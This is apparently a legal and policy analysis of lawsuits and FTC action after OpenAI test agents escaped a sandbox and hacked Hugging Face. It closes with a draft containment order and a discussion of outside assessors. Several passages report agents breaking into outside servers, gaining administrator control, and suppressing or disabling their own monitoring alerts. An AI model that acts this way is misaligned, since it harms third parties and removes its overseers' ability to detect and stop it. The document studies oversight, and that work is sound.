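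FTC officials have also shown little interest in writing a general code for AI. Ferguson testified that the FTC is a "law enforcer" and not a general economic regulator, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). Mufarrige supports only narrow rules backed by strong evidence and aimed at a clearly defined market failure. The FTC is therefore more likely to define containment through individual cases than through a rule covering every agent test.

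Ferguson has nevertheless taken a firm position on responsibility for agents. At an event in Austin on September 25, he objected to treating agents as independent beings and said that audit trails, which record what agents were told to do, often show that they followed instructions. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he said (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

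The comparison oversimplifies the July incident. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking exercises, and some of them recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But this does not excuse OpenAI, because it chose the exercises, the models and the sandbox. Under the comparison, the organization that runs a test is also responsible even when another company built the model. Taken literally, this would amount to strict liability, whereas Section 5 requires the FTC to prove deception or meet the unfairness test.

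Section 5 suits Ferguson's approach better than hacking law does. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that existing hacking laws are poorly equipped to cover agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires proof that a person intentionally accessed a computer. Under Section 5, the FTC would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

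Ferguson is also wary of a regulatory "moat," or rules that protect established companies by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. In September he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulation along with exemptions from antitrust law, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name a company, but Anthropic's chief executive had just asked for permission to coordinate with competitors on slowing development.

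That suspicion could affect which safeguards the FTC is willing to demand. If the FTC made all of OpenAI's plan compulsory, for example, smaller companies might have to buy monitoring and isolation designed for tens of thousands of agents. A case about a missing offline check would avoid most of this problem, because even a small laboratory can afford that check.

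## State and private lawsuits over containment failures

On November 16, 2026, before the FTC had finished its investigation, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), although eight other states had mentioned the attack in broader suits a month earlier.

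State law could define adequate containment before Section 5 does because it gives plaintiffs more ways to bring a case. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A violation of almost any other law counts as "unlawful", and the victims do not have to be consumers. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some weigh the harm against the benefits, some require a link to a policy established in another statute, and some apply the three conditions of the FTC's unfairness test.

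California also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that many people share. Courts judge whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, a test similar to the Hand formula. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to help pay to remove the paint.

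OpenAI could argue that the July attack violated Hugging Face's private rights and no public right, because it mainly hit that one company's servers, whereas lead paint was in a great many homes. California answers that any computer on the internet could be next. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state lists earlier incidents at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

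### What California calls inadequate

Bonta summarized the law at a press conference as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is more specific. The table pairs the complaint's main allegations with the duty each implies. OpenAI disputes the allegations in general terms.

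| What California alleges OpenAI did | What a developer should presumably do |
|---|---|
| Tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment | Match the isolation to the model's abilities |
| Left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments | Make up for any protection it removes |
| Ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Investigate early warnings and act on them |
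| Learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | Monitor agents well enough to discover an escape itself |
| Continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient | Stop until it has fixed the containment |
| Failed to follow its own internal policies | Follow the rules it has written for itself |
| Assured the public that it tested models under strict control | Describe its testing accurately |
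| Refused to give investigators details of all known incidents | Keep full incident records and share them with regulators |

This is the closest thing yet to an official American standard for containing AI agents during testing. Most of the duties also appear in the draft set out earlier. But the allegations do not establish how much isolation or monitoring would have been enough, which was also the main gap in the FTC's data-security complaints.

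Some of the allegations need qualification. A court should treat the removal of the product filters as a reason to require stronger isolation, not as careless in itself. The state's account of how OpenAI discovered the attack also differs from OpenAI's published timeline, in which the company's own staff made the connection on July 20.

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If so, a developer would need to keep both its monitors and its logs out of its agents' reach.

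California also says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap is better evidence that OpenAI misled the public than that it tested carelessly, because an agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that took over a server could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases it had identified were low-severity, with little or no impact. Without a description of each incident, outsiders cannot tell whether the 53 or more undisclosed cases were serious.

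### What California could win, and OpenAI's reply

California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which would hardly matter to OpenAI.

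The deception claim could cost OpenAI far more than a claim over how it ran its tests, because a court may count each misleading communication about them as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. None of these remedies would compensate Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers.

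Pusateri said California seemed to be singling out OpenAI for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab," according to Bot Mutiny. Other developers have had similar incidents, but under *The T.J. Hooper*, an industry-wide failing is no excuse. The reply may help California, because a problem that every major lab has identified is easier to foresee. OpenAI would have a better defense if it could show that no developer knew of a safeguard that would have worked. That would be difficult for the July test, because OpenAI had monitors that it had not turned on.

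California also says OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. A judge could settle the dispute by ordering OpenAI to produce its incident records, which might be the suit's most useful early result. Bot Mutiny found no report of a ruling by November 17, the day after the state sued.

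### The Legal Advocates suit

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29, seven weeks before California sued it in the same court. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorization.

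The group's main claim relies on California's computer-crime statute, Penal Code section 502, which makes it unlawful to knowingly access a computer, or cause someone else to access it, without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant." The statute lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue for damages, but Legal Advocates owned none of the computers involved, so it argues that the violation was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

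A private plaintiff can use that law only if it has lost money or property. Legal Advocates says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. That may be enough, because the California Supreme Court held in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna that an organization can meet this requirement with staff time spent responding to an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission. The time must be independent of the lawsuit, and OpenAI is likely to question whether it was, because Legal Advocates is an organization that brings lawsuits.

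The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack test programs, but nobody has shown that an employee wanted them to attack Hugging Face. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding proof of something one believes is probably true. OpenAI's staff knew before the July 7 restart that agents had used the package server to get online, but they had also tried to repair the server. That looks more like carelessness than willful blindness.

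Legal Advocates also argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by making outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, a claim that may not depend on knowledge. Lotz reports that the group criticizes OpenAI for disabling its cyber safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. A ruling on this claim could address how to run a test, while a ruling on the computer-crime claim might only establish that OpenAI is responsible when its agents break in.

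OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

### The law against blaming the AI

Both claims benefit from Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

The section does not make developers strictly liable. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and a defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the agents chose to attack on their own, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to.

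Those two arguments can be hard to separate. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is partly about what the agents did and partly about what OpenAI could have predicted. A judge would have to decide how much evidence of the agents' unpredictability a jury may hear. The section will change little if judges admit all of it as evidence about foreseeability, but if they exclude it, the section will come close to strict liability, which its wording does not support.

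The section may also fit Legal Advocates less well than it would fit Hugging Face, because it refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff," and the group's only loss is staff time it chose to spend on the incident.

### Suits aimed at development itself

California's suit targets only OpenAI, but on November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no reliable method to control their AI systems." The nonprofits cite the attack on Hugging Face and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

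This goes further than a duty of reasonable containment. If no method works, no amount of care would make a dangerous test acceptable, and the logical remedy is to stop. The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own predictions of catastrophe, which help show that the companies knew of a danger but are weak evidence that a particular test was unsafe or that an offline sandbox would have failed.

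Florida has also asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development work. It sued the company over ChatGPT in June, with claims that include negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction. Lotz describes it as a request to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now, while Bot Mutiny describes it as a ban on developing models without independent oversight. An independent overseer could safeguard testing by approving the isolation before each dangerous run.

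A ruling on a temporary injunction could be the first judicial opinion on these questions, because the judge must consider before any trial whether Florida is likely to win. But the June suit concerns a product that Floridians use. According to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state asks the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers and that its marketing and sale of ChatGPT are a nuisance. Uthmeier would have to connect those claims to models that OpenAI has not released.

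Iowa and seven other states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, mainly over safety claims and harm to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that all the suits raise concerns about rogue agents, but that Iowa added a separate count on OpenAI's testing of them. Similar claims are pending in nine states, including Florida, so developers could face several different versions of the reasonable-security duty.

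### What a victim must prove in negligence

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but it had not sued when Legal Advocates filed its case. Tyler Whitmer, who founded Legal Advocates, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, which may be one of those reasons.

Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, although the two companies had no agreement about the test. California law is favorable on this point because it generally requires everyone to use reasonable care to avoid injuring others, and courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. In deciding whether to make an exception, courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how much a duty would burden the defendant, and whether insurance is available. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite a warning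 in Anthropic's stock-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer could cite this possible lack of coverage as a reason to limit its duty, but it is also a reason to prevent such an incident.

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman is suing OpenAI in San Francisco over her stalker's use of ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Courts are usually reluctant to make a company protect strangers from another person's crimes. A case about an escaped agent should be simpler than this one, because the developer itself created and launched the agent that did the damage.

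The type of loss is a bigger obstacle, because plaintiffs suing in negligence can readily recover for injuries and damaged property, but often not for purely economic loss, meaning money lost without either. After a gas storage field near Los Angeles began leaking in 2015, thousands of residents moved out temporarily and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because it saw no sensible way to decide which of the many people affected should be paid.

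A software company that lost a day's work while Hugging Face repaired its servers would have much the same problem. Hugging Face has a better claim because the agents took control of its machines, which it then had to rebuild. OpenAI could reply that nothing was physically broken. The state computer-crime statute avoids this dispute by letting owners recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered their systems, but it again requires proof that OpenAI acted knowingly.

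A victim must also prove causation. OpenAI has admitted that its agents caused the Hugging Face intrusion, but Hugging Face would still need to show that better containment would have prevented or reduced the damage, as the bargee could have saved the *Anna C*'s cargo had he been aboard. OpenAI has estimated that its improved monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in, which is helpful evidence for Hugging Face. OpenAI would reply that those monitors did not exist in July.

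Individuals would find it much harder to prove causation. Suppose an agent opened a file containing a nurse's name, address and birth date, and a year later someone took out a loan in her name. The thief could have obtained the same details from many other breaches. The agents in the July test were looking for answers to an evaluation, which makes it less likely that the thief got the data from them. Without evidence that the data reached a criminal, she would probably lose.

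### The federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by victims, and it covers much of the economic loss that negligence law may not. Its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems. But the Act requires intentional access, which is an obstacle for plaintiffs in containment cases.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written for the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that an escaped agent could fit a provision that applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage." Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A prosecutor could argue that a developer was reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disabled the model's safeguards and left it with some connection to outside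 networks.

The argument has a gap because the recklessness standard applies only to the damage, and the plaintiff must still show that the access was intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers. He had designed the program to enter other people's machines, though he had not meant to damage them. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let a claim proceed over a remote update that had allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche had chosen to send that update, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline and did not choose to send them to Hugging Face.

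A plaintiff might argue that launching agents that are almost certain to break in amounts to intending the break-in. On the public facts, OpenAI knew of a serious risk on July 7, but not a near certainty. The argument would be stronger against a developer that repeated the same test after an escape without fixing the hole in its sandbox. Even then, the developer would probably argue that the suit is over negligently designed software, and the Act bars private suits of that kind.

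Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They still see a greater risk of prosecution since June 2, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order told the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. They advise companies to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and the person who approved any test with reduced safeguards. That record could rebut a charge of recklessness if the company followed the measures it recorded, but would support the charge if it did not.

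### What each route can produce

| Route | Main obstacle | What the plaintiff could win | What other developers could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's suit | Proving that poor containment was unfair or a public nuisance | Orders, penalties, restitution and profits | Which missing safeguards a judge considers unfair |
| Legal Advocates' suit | Its own standing and OpenAI's knowledge | An injunction | Whether a developer is liable for its agents' hacking |
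| Florida's request | Connecting ChatGPT to unreleased models | A temporary halt or outside oversight | Whether a judge will restrict development before trial |
| A victim's negligence suit | Economic loss and causation | Damages | How much a failure can cost |
| A federal hacking suit | Intentional access | Damages and an injunction | Whether launching a risky agent can count as intent |

California's suit has the best chance of producing a usable standard. Judges, not juries, decide claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so a trial could end with a judge's written reasons for finding a safeguard inadequate. A jury in a negligence case might only decide whether the defendant is liable and set damages. However, the trial judge's standard would not bind other California courts unless an appeals court adopted it in a published opinion, which could take years.

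California could also win without the court defining containment. If the judge found only that OpenAI had misled the public about its tests, other developers would learn to describe their sandboxes more carefully. The judge could find the deception claim easier to decide because it mostly requires comparing OpenAI's statements with its records.

A settlement is more likely than a final judgment, and it could come sooner. OpenAI might accept detailed testing rules to avoid large penalties and years of disclosing internal documents. As with the FTC's consent orders, the terms would bind only OpenAI, but other developers' lawyers would read them closely. A private settlement with Hugging Face would be less useful to those lawyers because the companies could keep it confidential and settle for money without changing any practice.

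The suits may also change testing before any of them is decided. Developers' lawyers can now read the allegations, and fixing a known security flaw costs less than defending a lawsuit over it. However, OpenAI announced its new controls before anyone sued over the Hugging Face attack, so those suits did not prompt them.

### Could federal law displace these claims?

Federal efforts to displace state AI law have not stopped these suits. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that address AI but rejected it that July, according to California Attorney General Bonta, who had opposed it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.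 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November 2026, according to Barmann.

Most of the claims against OpenAI rest on laws that apply to every business and are much older than AI agents, so a federal measure aimed at state "AI laws" might not affect them, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked negligence suits, because a duty of care enforced through damages is a requirement too. A similar clause in an AI statute could end the claims against OpenAI unless Congress expressly preserved them.

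Displacing state law would do less harm if Congress replaced it with a clear federal duty to contain agents. Without a replacement, victims would be left with the FTC, which rarely gets them compensation, and a hacking law that requires intent.

Section 1714.46 is more vulnerable to federal preemption than the older laws because it applies only to AI. If Congress preempted it but left general state law in place, California could continue its case against OpenAI. Without Section 1714.46, however, plaintiffs would have to answer the argument that the agents acted on their own.

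## Writing an order and checking that it is obeyed

A settlement with OpenAI or another developer would protect people only if someone could tell whether the company was obeying it. The FTC has written security orders since 2002, but for most of that time those orders contained very little that a judge could check.

### From a "reasonable" program to named safeguards

Like the LabMD order, the older settlements required a "reasonably designed" security program and usually an outside assessment every two years. The Atlantic Council found that this language changed little between cases, although the companies and their failings varied widely. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the LabMD order in 2018, objecting to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird).

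In 2019 the FTC issued seven data security orders with new terms. Law Street Media's *New FTC Data Security Orders Provide Better Guidance and Protection* lists the companies, including D-Link, the credit bureau Equifax and i-Dressup, which ran online games for children. Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, described the changes in January 2020. Bricker Graydon's *FTC announces new and improved data security guidance* explains that the orders now required specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring and encryption. Assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions and give the FTC their working papers. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and the board had to receive the written security program.

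Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, noted that the newest orders no longer used the word "reasonableness", but they thought its replacement was not much firmer. They had a point, because the new orders still began with a general duty to choose safeguards according to the sensitivity of the data and the likelihood of a breach, so a judge would have to weigh much the same things as before. The specific safeguards named in the orders are easier to enforce, because a judge can find out whether a company encrypted a database without deciding how much security is enough. The general duty is still useful because it can cover risks that nobody foresaw when the FTC wrote the order.

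The Illuminate and Illusory settlements are the current models for such an order. The final Illuminate order, which the FTC modified in response to public comment, gives the company 90 days to set up its security program, according to Government Technology. An independent assessor must examine the program at the start and then every two years. If Illuminate notifies another government body of an incident, it must tell the FTC within 14 days. The version the FTC first proposed also set deadlines for particular safeguards, such as revoking access within 30 days of a job change and scanning for vulnerabilities every four months.

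Illuminate's chief information security officer must sign the yearly certification, while at Illusory the chief executive must sign it. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that Illusory must also have "a way to quickly pause or limit the functioning of" any system that allows irrevocable actions, such as money transfers, if the system behaves unexpectedly. This is the closest term in either order to a rule for stopping an AI agent. But it would be hard to enforce against a company that took 40 minutes to pause a system, because experts could disagree about whether that was quick.

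Both orders last ten years instead of the usual twenty. A shorter term gives the FTC less time to seek penalties, but few security measures chosen in 2026 will still make sense in 2046. In an order against an AI developer, the two-year gap between assessments is a bigger problem than the ten-year term, because the developer could train, test and replace several models before the assessor returned.

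### When a company has to pay

Illuminate paid no money to the FTC. StateScoop noted that the order required improvements instead. The FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5, and since 2021 it has also had much less power to obtain refunds.

For decades the FTC asked federal courts to order refunds under a section of the FTC Act that lets courts issue injunctions. In one case, a court ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies misled people about the cost of payday loans, to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section authorizes courts to issue injunctions but not to order such payments.

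The FTC can still seek refunds for an unfair or deceptive practice by a longer route. It must first obtain a final administrative order, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that lied about its sandbox might meet that standard, but one that forgot to check an internet connection probably would not. A company can also agree to pay more than a court could have ordered. Illusory, for example, agreed to return to its users any recovered assets it still held.

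Breaking an order is far more expensive. By 2025 the maximum penalty had risen to $53,088 per violation, or per day for a continuing violation. Suppose an order requires a developer to monitor its agents, and the monitor is off for 90 days. The maximum penalty would be 90 × $53,088, or about $4.8 million. If the order instead required monitoring of each agent, and the developer ran 20,000 agents without it, a court could in principle count 20,000 violations, for a maximum of about $1.06 billion. Judges set the actual amount after considering factors such as the company's good faith and the harm done, but a drafter should still choose deliberately between the two wordings.

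### Companies that failed again under an order

Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over claims that it had made information public after telling users they could keep it private. The order became final in 2012 and required a privacy program, which an outside assessor had to review every two years. The accounting firm PwC examined the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had acquired users' data through a personality quiz. The data came from as many as 87 million people. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

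Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018) that the orders called for assessments, which were less demanding than most people's idea of an audit. An assessor could rely heavily on management's own statements about its controls. If a company described a procedure for vetting outside apps, the assessor could give a favorable assessment based on that description without finding out what happened to the data.

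Twitter's 2011 order followed two intrusions in which hackers had gained administrative control of its systems. In 2022 the company paid $150 million because, from 2013 to 2019, it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts and then used them to target advertising. The order required assessments of Twitter's security program, but even a thorough check of its firewalls could have missed this violation, which was a false statement about how the company used data.

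LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, settled with the FTC in 2010. In 2015 it agreed to pay $100 million over charges that included failing to maintain the security program the resulting order required. One commissioner dissented, partly because independent assessors had certified that LifeLock met the payment-card industry's security standard. The majority replied that such a certificate was relevant but did not determine whether security was reasonable.

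The FTC has tried to fix the assessments. Facebook's new order required assessors to do their own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and barred them from relying primarily on management's assertions. The FTC put similar terms into its security orders. Illuminate must also disclose material facts truthfully to its assessor, so misleading the assessor would itself violate the order. There is some evidence that the change helped. In 2023 the FTC said that Facebook's independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program, a much less favorable result than PwC's, though it meant the program still had gaps more than a decade after Facebook's first settlement.

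### A draft order for an AI developer

The order below would apply to "covered tests," meaning runs in which an agent has software tools and its model either scores at least as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking evaluation named in the order or has not yet been measured for hacking ability by the developer. The provisions turn parts of the containment duty into terms that a judge could enforce.

1. Before each covered test, the developer must list every outside computer that the agent may contact. It must set two network controls to refuse all other connections, including those made through a supporting service. The two controls may not share a server, a password or an administrator account.
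2. In the seven days before a covered test, and within 24 hours of any change to its network or supporting software, someone who did not build the sandbox must try to reach an unlisted computer through every service open to the agent. If an attempt succeeds, the developer may not start or continue the test until it has closed the route and repeated the trial.
3. An automated monitor must review every agent's actions within five minutes. The developer must pause the test if the monitor stops for longer than that. It must keep the records for one year in a place where no agent can change them.
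4. The developer must pause all runs of a covered test within 60 minutes of an alert that an agent has contacted an unlisted computer, gained administrator control of a supporting service, or exchanged messages with an agent assigned to work separately. It may continue only if staff record evidence within that hour that the alert was false. After a pause, an officer from outside the test team must sign a description of the cause and the repair before the test restarts.
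5. Within 72 hours of finding evidence that an agent entered someone else's computer without permission, the developer must notify the operator. It must send the FTC a description and the relevant records within 14 days.
6. Every six months, an assessor approved by the FTC must repeat the trial in provision 2 and hold an unannounced drill of provision 4. The developer may not withhold or misstate any material fact. Each year its chief executive must certify compliance or list every failure.

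Under these terms, a judge would not have to settle the contest between experts that Tjoflat feared in the LabMD case. If the FTC alleges that a pause took three hours, the judge can check the time stamps. Provision 1 requires a setting rather than a result, so a developer would not violate it just because an agent found an unknown flaw in both controls. The developer would violate it, however, by letting a package server contact any address on the internet, even if no agent ever used that route.

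Under *FTC v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), the terms of an FTC order must be reasonably related to the original violation, but they need not be limited to its precise form. All six provisions would be easy to justify after an incident like OpenAI's, but harder to justify against a company whose only violation was a misleading advertisement.

A precise order also has drawbacks. Provision 1 would not prevent an agent from doing damage through a computer on the list. A developer could not run an experiment like AISI's, which needed the open internet, unless the order allowed exceptions. The FTC could grant one when the developer explains in writing why the test needs the connection and what will stop the agent from misusing it. The terms of the exception would have to be as definite as the rest of the order.

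### Keeping the order up to date

The duties to keep records, notify victims and certify compliance should remain workable for ten years. The threshold based on GPT-5.6 Sol would become outdated first. Once ordinary models pass it, the order would cover almost every test with tools, including many that pose little danger by then. The list of events that trigger a pause would also become incomplete as agents find new ways to cause trouble.

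The 60-minute limit could become dangerously long as agents get faster. The July agents needed about 13 hours to gain administrator access across Hugging Face's servers. Agents working ten times as fast would need about 78 minutes. A team that used its full hour would then have only about 18 minutes to spare, or possibly no time at all if the alert came late.

A review clause could lower the limit automatically. Every six months, the assessor would run the developer's most capable agent in a closed copy of a company network and measure how long it took to gain administrator control after its first forbidden connection. The new limit would be half the shortest time recorded, if that was less than the current limit. In the example, it would fall from 60 minutes to 39. The duty would stay precise because both sides would know the new limit before anyone had to comply with it. The assessor would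 have to choose the agent and run the test, since a developer could otherwise get a longer limit by using a slow agent.

The threshold and the list of triggers require more judgment. The developer should propose changes to them at the same six-month review and after any incident it reports under provision 5, and the assessor should comment on the proposals. The FTC Act allows the agency to modify an order when changed facts or the public interest require it, after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. That procedure can be slow if the company objects. Meta challenged the FTC in court after the agency proposed tightening Facebook's order in 2023. A developer would have more reason to cooperate if the review could also remove rules that no longer help, as the FTC eventually did with forced password changes.

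### Who could check compliance?

An accounting or consulting firm has the staff to examine a large company, but it may also want the company's business. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it says the money should come from a pooled fund or the government. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

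METR has more experience with dangerous models, and its recent work at Anthropic shows how much a review depends on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions and cause a catastrophe. The METR researchers worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's report on itself, and they called their October review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions.

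Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." This matters for any regulator who wants to rely on the verdict, because its main basis will weaken as models improve.

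Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. It also listed ways these conclusions could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believed. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

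An assessor under the draft order would have a more manageable job. A tester can find out whether a sandbox refuses a particular connection, or whether staff answer an alert at three in the morning, but can't try every situation in which a model might misbehave. The order should therefore limit the assessor to such checks and leave broader judgments about a model's safety to a separate review. A yearly certificate that a developer's models are "aligned" would risk giving the same false comfort as PwC's assessment of Facebook.

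METR's access to Anthropic has since improved. For an evaluation published in September, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company laptops and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company knows. Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require redactions in certain categories, but METR may say whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

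The first results show that redactions can weaken a public report even when the company has no veto. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. An assessor under an FTC order should send the agency an unredacted report, since the FTC Act already bars the agency from publishing trade secrets. The company could then ask for redactions in the public version without hiding anything from the agency.

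An assessor with extensive access can still disagree with the developer. METR drew on the same extensive access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Preparing for an assessment can also uncover incidents that the developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff were assembling transcripts for METR in August when they noticed a set that their own search had missed. That set contained the fourth break-in by Claude, which had happened in January.

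Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its people are too close to the labs, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

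He is right that an assessor invited in by the developer lacks a regulator's authority. An FTC order would address that objection, because the developer could not dismiss the assessor after an unwelcome finding. The order could also fix the assessor's fee in advance, bar it from selling the developer other services, and require it to disclose personal ties. Accenture would have trouble meeting the ban on other services at Anthropic. METR might meet it, but the FTC has been seeking information from METR in an FTC investigation and would have to resolve any conflict before approving METR as the assessor.

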